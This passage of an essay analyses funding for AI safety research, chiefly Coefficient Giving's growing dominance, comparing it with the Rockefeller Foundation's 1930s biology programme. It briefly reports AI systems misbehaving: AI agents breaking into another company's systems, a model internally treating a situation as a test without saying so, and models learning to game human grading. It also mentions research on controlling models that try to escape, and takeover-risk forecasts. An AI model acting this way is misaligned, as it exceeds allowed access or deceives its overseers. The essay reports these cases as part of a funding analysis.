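The field's nearest equivalent to the Rockefeller Foundation is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It looks for promising projects and recommends them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Besides AI, it also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion.

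### From $46 million to $1 billion a year

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* dates the organisation's support for AI safety to 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate that all AI safety spending in 2017 came to only $9 million. Its own count, based on the funders' grants databases, shows that Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, gave about $4 million. Open Philanthropy provided 57 per cent of the three funders' total.

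The funder's own figures for later years are much higher. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

The rise from $46 million to $168 million in one year is probably exaggerated, because the 2023 count used a narrow definition of safety research, while Coefficient's figures also cover security and "fieldbuilding", such as courses and career grants. Coefficient's figures also measure commitments, so a three-year grant counts entirely in the year Coefficient promises it. The grants database can't show how large the rise really was. Open Philanthropy warned that the database was increasingly inaccurate because it generally left out grants that other donors made on Open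 Philanthropy's advice.

Estimates of the funder's share of philanthropic money differ even more. Todd, who had helped recommend grants for Tallinn's fund, put it at more than half in late 2024 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. But in October 2025 Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimated that philanthropists had spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which $168 million is 22 to 37 per cent. The two estimates probably define the field differently, and the $168 million may leave out some of Coefficient's grants for policy work.

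The best recent source, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, lists eleven funders as of mid-2026. It relies on public grants, funders' announcements and some guesswork, and a few grants appear twice because some funders give to each other.

| Year | Coefficient's AI safety money | Share of philanthropy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | 57% | Grants of three funds |
| 2024 | $168 million | Over 50% | Todd's estimate |
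| 2024 | $168 million | 22% to 37% | Comparison with climate giving |
| 2025 | $351 million to $400 million | 70% to 72% | Coefficient's own figure or the bulletin's, with the bulletin's figures for other funders |
| 2026, expected | About $1 billion | 56% | The bulletin's forecasts for nine funders |

Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is lower, although it is giving far more, because the other funders' giving grows from about $154 million to $780 million in the bulletin's forecast. Much of that growth is uncertain. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year.

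### Who decides

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, leads its work on AI and biosecurity (Coefficient Giving, *Emily Oehlsen*). According to the bulletin, 70 people work on AI safety grants at Coefficient, out of roughly 110 at all eleven funders. But a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute.

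Individual staff members therefore control a lot of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, one of Coefficient's team leaders expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. According to the post, some grants begin as applications, which the investigator may reshape, others renew earlier grants, and the rest begin when staff decide that an organisation should exist and recruit someone to found it. Coefficient has been shifting towards this last method, which goes further than Weaver usually did when he encouraged a scientist to take up a problem.

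According to the post, money goes unspent because there are too few grantmakers. One commenter doubted this because the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter named five organisations that could each usefully spend another $10 million. The team leader replied that some groups want to limit their dependence on Coefficient, some would spend extra money less well than others, and some are waiting for a staff member to look at them. The last reason supports the commenter's complaint. If a good organisation has to wait because two or three people are busy, relying on so few deciders is a drawback, even if they decide well.

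Donors can also rule out whole areas. Todd listed several that Good Ventures had stopped funding by late 2024, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and outreach to high schools. He guessed that organisations in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high in a recent round of Tallinn's fund. Those exclusions may have changed since, but they show how much two donors' preferences could matter.

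Coefficient also advises donors other than its main ones, including more than 20 on AI safety by October 2025. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Some of that $200 million may appear under other names in a list of funders, although Coefficient's staff helped choose the grants.

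### Other foundations and the money from AI companies

The largest new foundation is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a big stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In March, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, mostly on purposes other than AI safety, such as research on Alzheimer's disease and the effects of AI on jobs. In June, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". This covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people's use of AI and the safety of AI models, so only part of it is AI safety research in the usual sense. The bulletin nevertheless counts $250 million for the foundation in 2026, extrapolating from the $130 million.

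Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give $100 million in 2026. The bulletin's forecast is about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $20 million from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI development and off-switches, while Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research.

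Employees and founders of AI companies may soon give much more. In a September 2026 interview, when Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, used an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion. Just 2.5 per cent of this annual sum would match everything Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

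Nobody knows whether it will. Berger said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who decide separately. Many of these donors also care about other causes. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign among AI company staff that raised $2.3 million for farm animals, after donors used up an initial $250,000 of matching money in less than two days. Expected money can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, which the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange had started, gave about $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022 and closed that November when the exchange went bankrupt.

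Some funders are already preparing for the new money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and that its replacement will back early-stage projects so that the field has enough organisations to absorb larger sums.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that if independent researchers depend on donations from people who own shares in AI companies, the money for checking those companies will rise and fall with their value. One of Stan's examples is Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, before either company had listed, so Stan's objection applies more to the expected wave of donations than to that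 grant.

### Governments and AI companies

Government money is harder to add up. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and does its own research. The United States and other countries have similar institutes. Berger told Smith that these institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Universities also receive public money, but philanthropy supplies some of it. Of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

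The biggest uncertainty is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, says only that the companies invest "substantial resources". The funding overview estimated $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is based on guesses about team sizes multiplied by typical salaries, then roughly doubled to cover other costs. It assumes that Anthropic had 164 employees, so it is far too low for 2026, and it probably understates the cost of computing.

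Even the companies might struggle to give an exact figure, because much of their safety work also improves their products. According to the overview, OpenAI invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so its cost could reasonably count as either safety or product development.

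A broader definition of safety research can greatly increase the total. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for AI tools, training and technical help to defend operators of essential services against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). This is not safety research as defined here, but counting it would add as much as Coefficient's whole AI safety budget for the year.

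### Is Coefficient dominant?

The answer depends mainly on whether the total includes company spending. In the table below, Coefficient's 2026 giving is set at $1 billion, and the figures for the other foundations are the bulletin's forecasts. The government and company figures are assumptions, chosen to show how much they affect the answer.

| What the 2026 total includes | Total | Coefficient's share |
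|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $1.78 billion | 56% |
| Philanthropy, with a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million | $1.59 billion | 63% |
| All philanthropy, $0.1 billion from governments and $0.5 billion from companies | $2.38 billion | 42% |
| The same, with $2 billion from companies | $3.88 billion | 26% |
| The same, with $5 billion from companies | $6.88 billion | 15% |

Coefficient's share is less than half if governments and companies together spend more than $220 million. At the overview's figure of $600,000 for each researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, that would pay for only about 370 people. The companies very likely spend more than $220 million, and may well spend more than all the foundations combined.

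Coefficient is still clearly the dominant funder for researchers outside the companies. They can't normally apply for a company's internal budget, and few other funders could replace a large grant. In late 2024 Todd wrote that Good Ventures often supplied 80 per cent of a grantee's money. Coefficient says many of its main grantees now want to keep any single source below half of their funding, so a dollar from another funder can allow them to accept one more from Good Ventures.

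American biologists depended on the foundations in much the same way in the 1930s. Unlike them, many AI safety researchers can take a job at a company and continue largely the same work there, although this doesn't help those who want to examine the companies from outside.

### How concentrated the money is

The strongest concentration in philanthropic funding for AI safety is in who decides where the money goes. Weaver's early projects had an effective number of 3.4 fields. The same calculation applied to AI safety funders gives the equivalent of 1.8 equally sized funders for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, even though the bulletin lists eleven. Both numbers may be too high, since some of the smaller funders receive money or advice from Coefficient.

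The money is less concentrated by institution, at least by number of grants. By the bulletin's count, Coefficient made 226 public grants in 2025. But the largest grants have grown quickly. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on making AI systems follow human intentions. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The three grants total about 30 per cent of $1 billion.

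Coefficient is concentrating more of its giving on AI safety. The field accounted for about 12 per cent of Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2024, but should make up about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Within AI safety, though, it supports a wide range of techniques. In 2024 its technical team spent roughly $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do. It has also paid for research on the inner workings of models, on mathematical proofs that software is correct, and on ways to keep a model under control even if it tries to escape.

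| | Weaver's division in the 1930s | Coefficient Giving's AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the field | No exact figure, but the foundations were the main source for individual research in American universities | About 56% of philanthropy in 2026; perhaps 15% to 42% of all money |
| Deciders | Four officers in 1938, with trustees approving larger grants | About 70 staff, usually two for each grant |
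| Typical grant | $20,000, or nearly $0.5 million in today's money | Median of $257,000 up to 2024; average of $1.8 million in 2025 |
| Length | Usually three years, sometimes five or seven | Two or three years for the recent Redwood and Epoch grants |
| Other payers | Few for university research before the war | Other foundations, governments and AI companies |

Coefficient has many more staff than Weaver had, but each handles a similar amount of money. Its $1 billion for 2026 is about $14 million for each of its 70 staff. In 1938 Weaver's division appropriated about $700,000 for each of its four officers, or roughly $16 million in today's money, though more than half of the total went to the University of Chicago.

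## What the case suggests for a dominant funder of AI safety

In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held a contest on how donors could spend perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI go well, and asked entrants to imagine they were running the OpenAI Foundation. Eric Gilliam's entry, reprinted in FreakTakes' *turning risk appetite into impact*, proposes Weaver as the model. Gilliam recommends that a funder specialise in one very young field, diversify very little, and keep funding the field for years even if it produces few results. He thinks AI's donors are rich enough to fund several people like Weaver at once, each in a separate field.

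Gilliam suggests new scientific fields, instruments for biology, and slow practical experiments that universities neglect. He is mostly not writing about AI safety, but the foundation he is advising also funds that work, and readers could easily apply his advice to it.

Coefficient Giving, under its old name, looked for precedents in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It chose young fields partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. The cases included bioethics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but not molecular biology. One of the main findings was that fields vary hugely in who funds them, how actively philanthropists steer them, and how much of their growth comes from outside events. The Second World War was a very large outside event for molecular biology, so it is risky to rely on that case alone. The Rockefeller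 Foundation lists molecular biology among many fields it helped to start, along with public health and area studies.

### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI safety, Gilliam's advice amounts to this:

1. Weaver's programme was concentrated.
2. Its concentration caused much of molecular biology's takeoff.
3. AI safety resembles early molecular biology in the respects that mattered.
4. The main funder of AI safety should therefore concentrate its money.

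"Concentrated" has to mean the same thing throughout, and it is easy to slide from one meaning to another.

Gilliam says that about 80 per cent of the division's budget went into molecular biology for roughly two decades before the double helix. Weaver's totals fit that only if molecular biology includes all of experimental biology, which received 89 per cent of the money that did not go to agriculture or viruses. The share falls to 46 per cent if we count only the work that he assigned to particular fields.

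A funder who copied what Weaver actually did would pick an area about as wide as experimental biology, back many methods within it, give modest sums to many laboratories, and leave the decisions to a few people. Coefficient already does most of this, so the analogy, taken literally, supports something close to its present policy. It offers no precedent for concentrating further on one technique or a handful of organisations. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution looks more like one of Rose's gifts than one of Weaver's.

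### What concentration added

The evidence suggests that the programme brought the takeoff forward by two to five years compared with no Foundation money for biology, but only by zero to three years compared with spending the same money on fellowships across the sciences. The second comparison matters more here because Coefficient will spend its money either way. Crediting concentration itself with "much of the takeoff" therefore overstates its effect.

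A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that even a small saving of time might be decisive for AI safety. The structure of haemoglobin could wait a few years, but a safety method that arrives a year after the dangerous systems may be almost worthless. But the saving probably shrinks with the time available. If the programme took two to five years off work that would otherwise have lasted 22 to 25 years, it saved between 9 and 20 per cent of the time. The same percentages of a three-year effort would be three to seven months. This calculation is crude, but it is more realistic than expecting to save the whole five years again.

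### Tools from neighbouring sciences

Weaver could fund instruments that already worked. Svedberg had weighed proteins and the Braggs had solved crystal structures years before the programme paid to spread either method in biology. AI safety researchers most want to measure whether a model has goals that its makers did not intend, and no neighbouring science has an instrument for that. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that even detecting deception depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult.

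The closest match to Weaver's technique transfer may be computer security, an established profession with tested methods. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the AI companies don't protect their methods well enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly a year. But the companies would have to make these fixes to their own systems, so a foundation can't buy this improvement the way the Rockefeller Foundation bought Wisconsin an ultracentrifuge.

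### Knowing when a bet has failed

Weaver could find out fairly quickly that Wrinch's cyclols were a mistake, because Pauling could test them with a calculation that other chemists could check.

AI safety researchers have more trouble agreeing. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements, and then revise their scores. They kept only the 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt strongly. Even on these easier cases, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Experts also disagreed about proposals in the 1930s, and research may be easier to judge once the results are in, though the recent history of interpretability suggests that it isn't always.

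### Interpretability as a bet on a technique

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to find out how it arrives at its answers. The most ambitious hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

Researchers soon found that single neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. They therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

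In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this ambition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues proposed working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple ways of steering a model had beaten more complex methods. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

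Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had aimed to understand networks fully but now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may catch less.

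Some of the newer work has been useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn its internal numbers into a text description, and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the text. The second copy can rebuild them well only if the text carries much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model's internal numbers represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Anthropic now uses such tools in its monitoring, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

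A funder who had put everything into full reverse-engineering in 2021 would therefore have seen two of the leading teams give up that plan within about five years. But it isn't clear that the bet failed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that many early studies used. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the model's design. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers went wrong by studying second networks, and the original goal is more attainable than most of them think.

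In a LessWrong reply, testingthewaters (2026, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) praises the work but regrets that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the companies' private models. So after five years of work by hundreds of researchers, specialists disagree about whether the original aim was a mistake, and they can't access some of the evidence that could settle the question.

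Judging research by quick results is also risky. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers have to beat methods that need fewer resources on a short-run measure, the work that survives is whatever does well on that measure, even if it explains little. Perutz would have failed such a test until 1953. But Rashevsky's mathematical biology would also have needed patience, and it never produced much in return.

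The methods Weaver funded remained useful even though the belief that genes were proteins was mistaken. A funder could likewise support interpretability tools that remain useful whichever theory of neurons is correct. Coefficient could afford to fund pragmatic interpretability, Cammarata's alternative and a slower project or two. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. At $600,000 each, the earlier estimate for a researcher at an AI company, they would cost $18 million to $36 million a year, or less than 4 per cent of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

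### Equipment, successors and the goal

Computing power seems to be the modern counterpart of the ultracentrifuge, but some useful research needs little of it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), experts and AI models attempted machine-learning research tasks with a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, for up to 40 hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, 40 hours would cost $120. Other experiments cost far more, but a foundation with $1 billion a year can pay for a lot of computing.

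Access to the companies' models is a harder threshold to meet because money alone isn't enough. A company can refuse to let outsiders inspect its best model, especially if it expects criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained tools for popular open models, which helps outsiders learn the method but not apply it to Claude. A large foundation might bargain for access better than a small one, which is a modest point in favour of having a large one, though a government could require companies to grant access.

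Weaver could leave molecular biology because governments took over the funding. AI companies already pay for much of the safety work that helps them, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. A philanthropist could leave such work to the companies fairly soon. But if OpenAI bought Goodfire, Goodfire's researchers could no longer act as an independent check on OpenAI. The National Institutes of Health had no comparable stake in what biologists discovered about proteins.

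The two funders also want different things. Weaver could reasonably count a larger and more capable field as success, but growth in AI safety is useful only if it makes particular systems safer by the time companies build them. Interpretability grew enormously, so a funder who counted researchers and papers would have judged it a great success, even though the leaders of two of the main teams believe its original aim receded.

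The resemblance was closer in 2015, when AI safety was still a small field and dangerous systems seemed further off. Gilliam's advice might have suited Open Philanthropy well then.

### Nineteen years and three years

Weaver's grants preceded the Nobel Prizes on Beadle's list by more than 19 years on average. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano warned an audience in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano was speaking for himself, and a funder shouldn't plan around one person's forecast. But he knows the field very well, and even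 a forecast much longer than his would fall short of 19 years.

Since Nobel committees are slow, it is fairer to count from the start of support to the results.

| Support began | First useful result | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| Ephrussi's fellowship, 1934 | Eye transplants with Beadle, 1935 (1 year) | Beadle and Tatum's mould mutants, 1941 (7 years) |
| Delbrück's fellowship, 1937 | Measurements of phage growth, 1939 (2 years) | Mutation in bacteria, 1943 (6 years) |
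| Pauling's grants, 1932 | How oxygen binds haemoglobin, 1936 (4 years) | Alpha helix, 1951 (19 years) |
| Perutz's salary, 1939 | The heavy-atom method, 1953 (14 years) | Shape of haemoglobin's chains, 1959 (20 years) |

These are some of the programme's best investments, but only Ephrussi and Delbrück had a useful result within three years. Both used cheap organisms that bred quickly. None of the best-known results would have met a three-year deadline.

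How heavily this should count against slow research depends on the chance that it arrives too late. Suppose that the chance of running out of time is the same every year, either 10 per cent or one in three:

| Years until the research pays off | Chance it is in time at 10% a year | Chance it is in time at one in three a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 30% |
| 7 | 48% | 6% |
| 19 | 14% | 0.05% |

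If the annual risk is 10 per cent, a 19-year project must be worth about five times as much as a three-year project to be as good a bet. If the annual risk is one in three, it must be worth more than 600 times as much. The risk will not stay constant, since developers may slow down or the forecasts may be wrong. A funder who thinks either is likely has good reason to keep funding some slow research, particularly if everyone else is abandoning it. But applying Weaver's patience to the whole budget would be a mistake.

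### When AI systems do the research

AI could make the old time scales obsolete. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight research tasks in which either a model or a human expert designed the experiments and the same coding agent ran them. Each task's baseline was the best attempt by one of their 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the baseline in the computing needed to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. That advantage has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

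Doing 19 years of research in three would require a 6.3-fold speed-up. If the trend continued, the models would reach that figure within four or five months of Opus 5.5. On this reasoning, someone who started a project like Perutz's today might finish in time.

This has two problems. First, Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which have doubled relative to the experts' only every 14.6 months, so most of the recent gain is in reaching a good answer sooner. Second, their tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, whereas much safety research is hard to check. On the paired proposals that Baig and colleagues used, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human level. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what scientists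 went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions of research but were much weaker on concrete approaches.

If AI systems can run experiments cheaply but can't yet judge which safety work is worth doing, judgement becomes relatively scarcer. A funder could use these systems to look for errors in proposals, but shouldn't let them choose grants.

A dominant funder could also pay now for what AI systems will need if they are to do safety research later. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. They would need precise problems and tests that they can't pass by cheating, and people would need to be able to check their answers. The Rockefeller Foundation did something similar before 1946, when it helped prepare laboratories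 for government money it could not have foreseen. A weakness of the plan is that people would be asking systems they don't fully trust to work out how to make such systems trustworthy. Christiano warns that models are learning to game the way people grade them. That makes tests that are hard to cheat more valuable, but it also means that nobody should rely on this plan alone.

### The case for spreading the money

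A worked example shows why a funder might spread its bets. Suppose three approaches to safety each have a 40 per cent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent

To do equally well by funding only one approach, the extra money would have to nearly double its chance of success. But approaches chosen by the same people may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all three rest on a false assumption and fail together. For each to keep its overall chance of 40 per cent, it must have a 57 per cent chance when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one works is then:

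0.7 × (1 − 0.43³) = 64 per cent

Spreading is still much better than a single bet, but about a third of the benefit has gone.

Coefficient's staff share some assumptions, which they worked hard to get right. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes an in-house team that investigated the main beliefs behind the organisation's priorities and summed up its early hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith considers this prescient, and at least the first part looks more accurate every month. Careful research makes a shared mistake less likely, and publishing it allows critics to find one. But careful people can still share a mistake, as most of Weaver's biologists did when they expected genes to be proteins. If a mistake survives at Coefficient, it can affect hundreds of grants at once.

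Applicants also adapt to the funder, as Flexner complained in 1934. A researcher whose salary depends on a grant has a strong reason to describe the work in the funder's terms, and after a few years may well think in those terms. Choosing people through personal contacts could make this worse. *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* (Barany, 2018) describes a 1946 booklet for Rockefeller officers that emphasised applicants' connections and future potential. Newcomers who need connections will learn what to propose from people who already have grants.

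Pauling's work is the best answer to this complaint. He turned to proteins partly because Weaver would pay for the research, and biology benefited. Funders should sometimes change what people work on. But rivals in Cambridge and elsewhere tested Pauling's ideas, and his theory of antibodies turned out to be wrong. Safety research has fewer decisive tests, so a wrong idea that suits the funder can last longer.

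When a dominant funder refuses an idea, the danger is that no one else will fund it. A researcher turned down by Coefficient has more alternatives, including jobs at AI companies, than a biologist whom Weaver refused in 1935 had. But a company is unlikely to pay for a hostile investigation of its own models, and people with unpopular views about what safety requires may still depend on one or two decision-makers.

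The Rockefeller organisations avoided this problem once, more or less by accident, because Avery worked at the Rockefeller Institute and didn't have to fit Weaver's priorities. Together, the Institute and the Foundation did better than Weaver's division could have done alone. A donor could do this deliberately by giving part of its money to people who have different beliefs and don't have to consult the main staff. Gilliam's several Weavers would have the same advantage if they really were independent.

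Dividing the money among many funders has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. Weaver's officers knew their grantees well, could approve an unusual request quickly, and could support a scientist for a decade. Ten small funders with two part-time advisers each might do none of this, and might all reject the same strange idea. Several well-staffed funders are therefore probably better than many tiny ones.

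### Practices worth copying

The best-supported practice is to let good people change direction. Delbrück's switch from flies to phages and the study of Howard Hughes investigators both support this, though the study is imperfect. Flexibility is also useful whatever the forecast. A five-year commitment makes less sense if only three years may remain, although it can still help an organisation hire.

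The evidence for emergency grants to researchers who would otherwise have to stop work is nearly as strong, and the best of it comes from Perutz's case and Soros's grants in Russia. The need is narrower in AI safety because companies will hire many of the people who lose a grant. Emergency grants would most help researchers who want to stay independent of those companies.

The evidence for backing several techniques is moderate. Weaver backed several, studies of grant size mostly find diminishing returns, and the disagreement over interpretability shows how hard it is to pick the right technique in advance. But work in a new field may still require a minimum level of funding to produce results, so each approach needs enough people and computing to be tested fairly.

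Keeping a reserve for surprises makes sense, but the evidence for it is weaker. Weaver kept a small one, and discoveries as important as Avery's and paper chromatography came from outside his plan. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight, and they don't show how large a reserve should be. Gilliam says Weaver used about a fifth of his budget to explore possible next fields. That share is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested it. The reserve would work better if someone other than the usual staff could spend it.

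Outside appraisal has a mixed record. Pauling was right about Wrinch, and Edsall's forecast for the whole programme was excellent. But the 1934 panel reached no clear conclusion, and Fosdick dismissed most of its objections. Appraisers seem most useful when they have a definite technical claim to examine. The discussion stage that Baig and colleagues used is worth copying. Finding appraisers who don't depend on Coefficient for money will be difficult, and at least some should come from other fields.

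A planned exit is the lesson the case supports least. Weaver left American biology when other funders arrived, and the field flourished, but it probably would have flourished whenever he left. He may have left continental Europe too early. A dominant funder of AI safety could decide in advance when to stop funding each line of work. For example, it could leave a technique to AI companies once they pay for it and publish the results. It could hand over independent scrutiny of those companies only to a government or another funder with no stake in them, and it should be ready to keep paying if neither appears.
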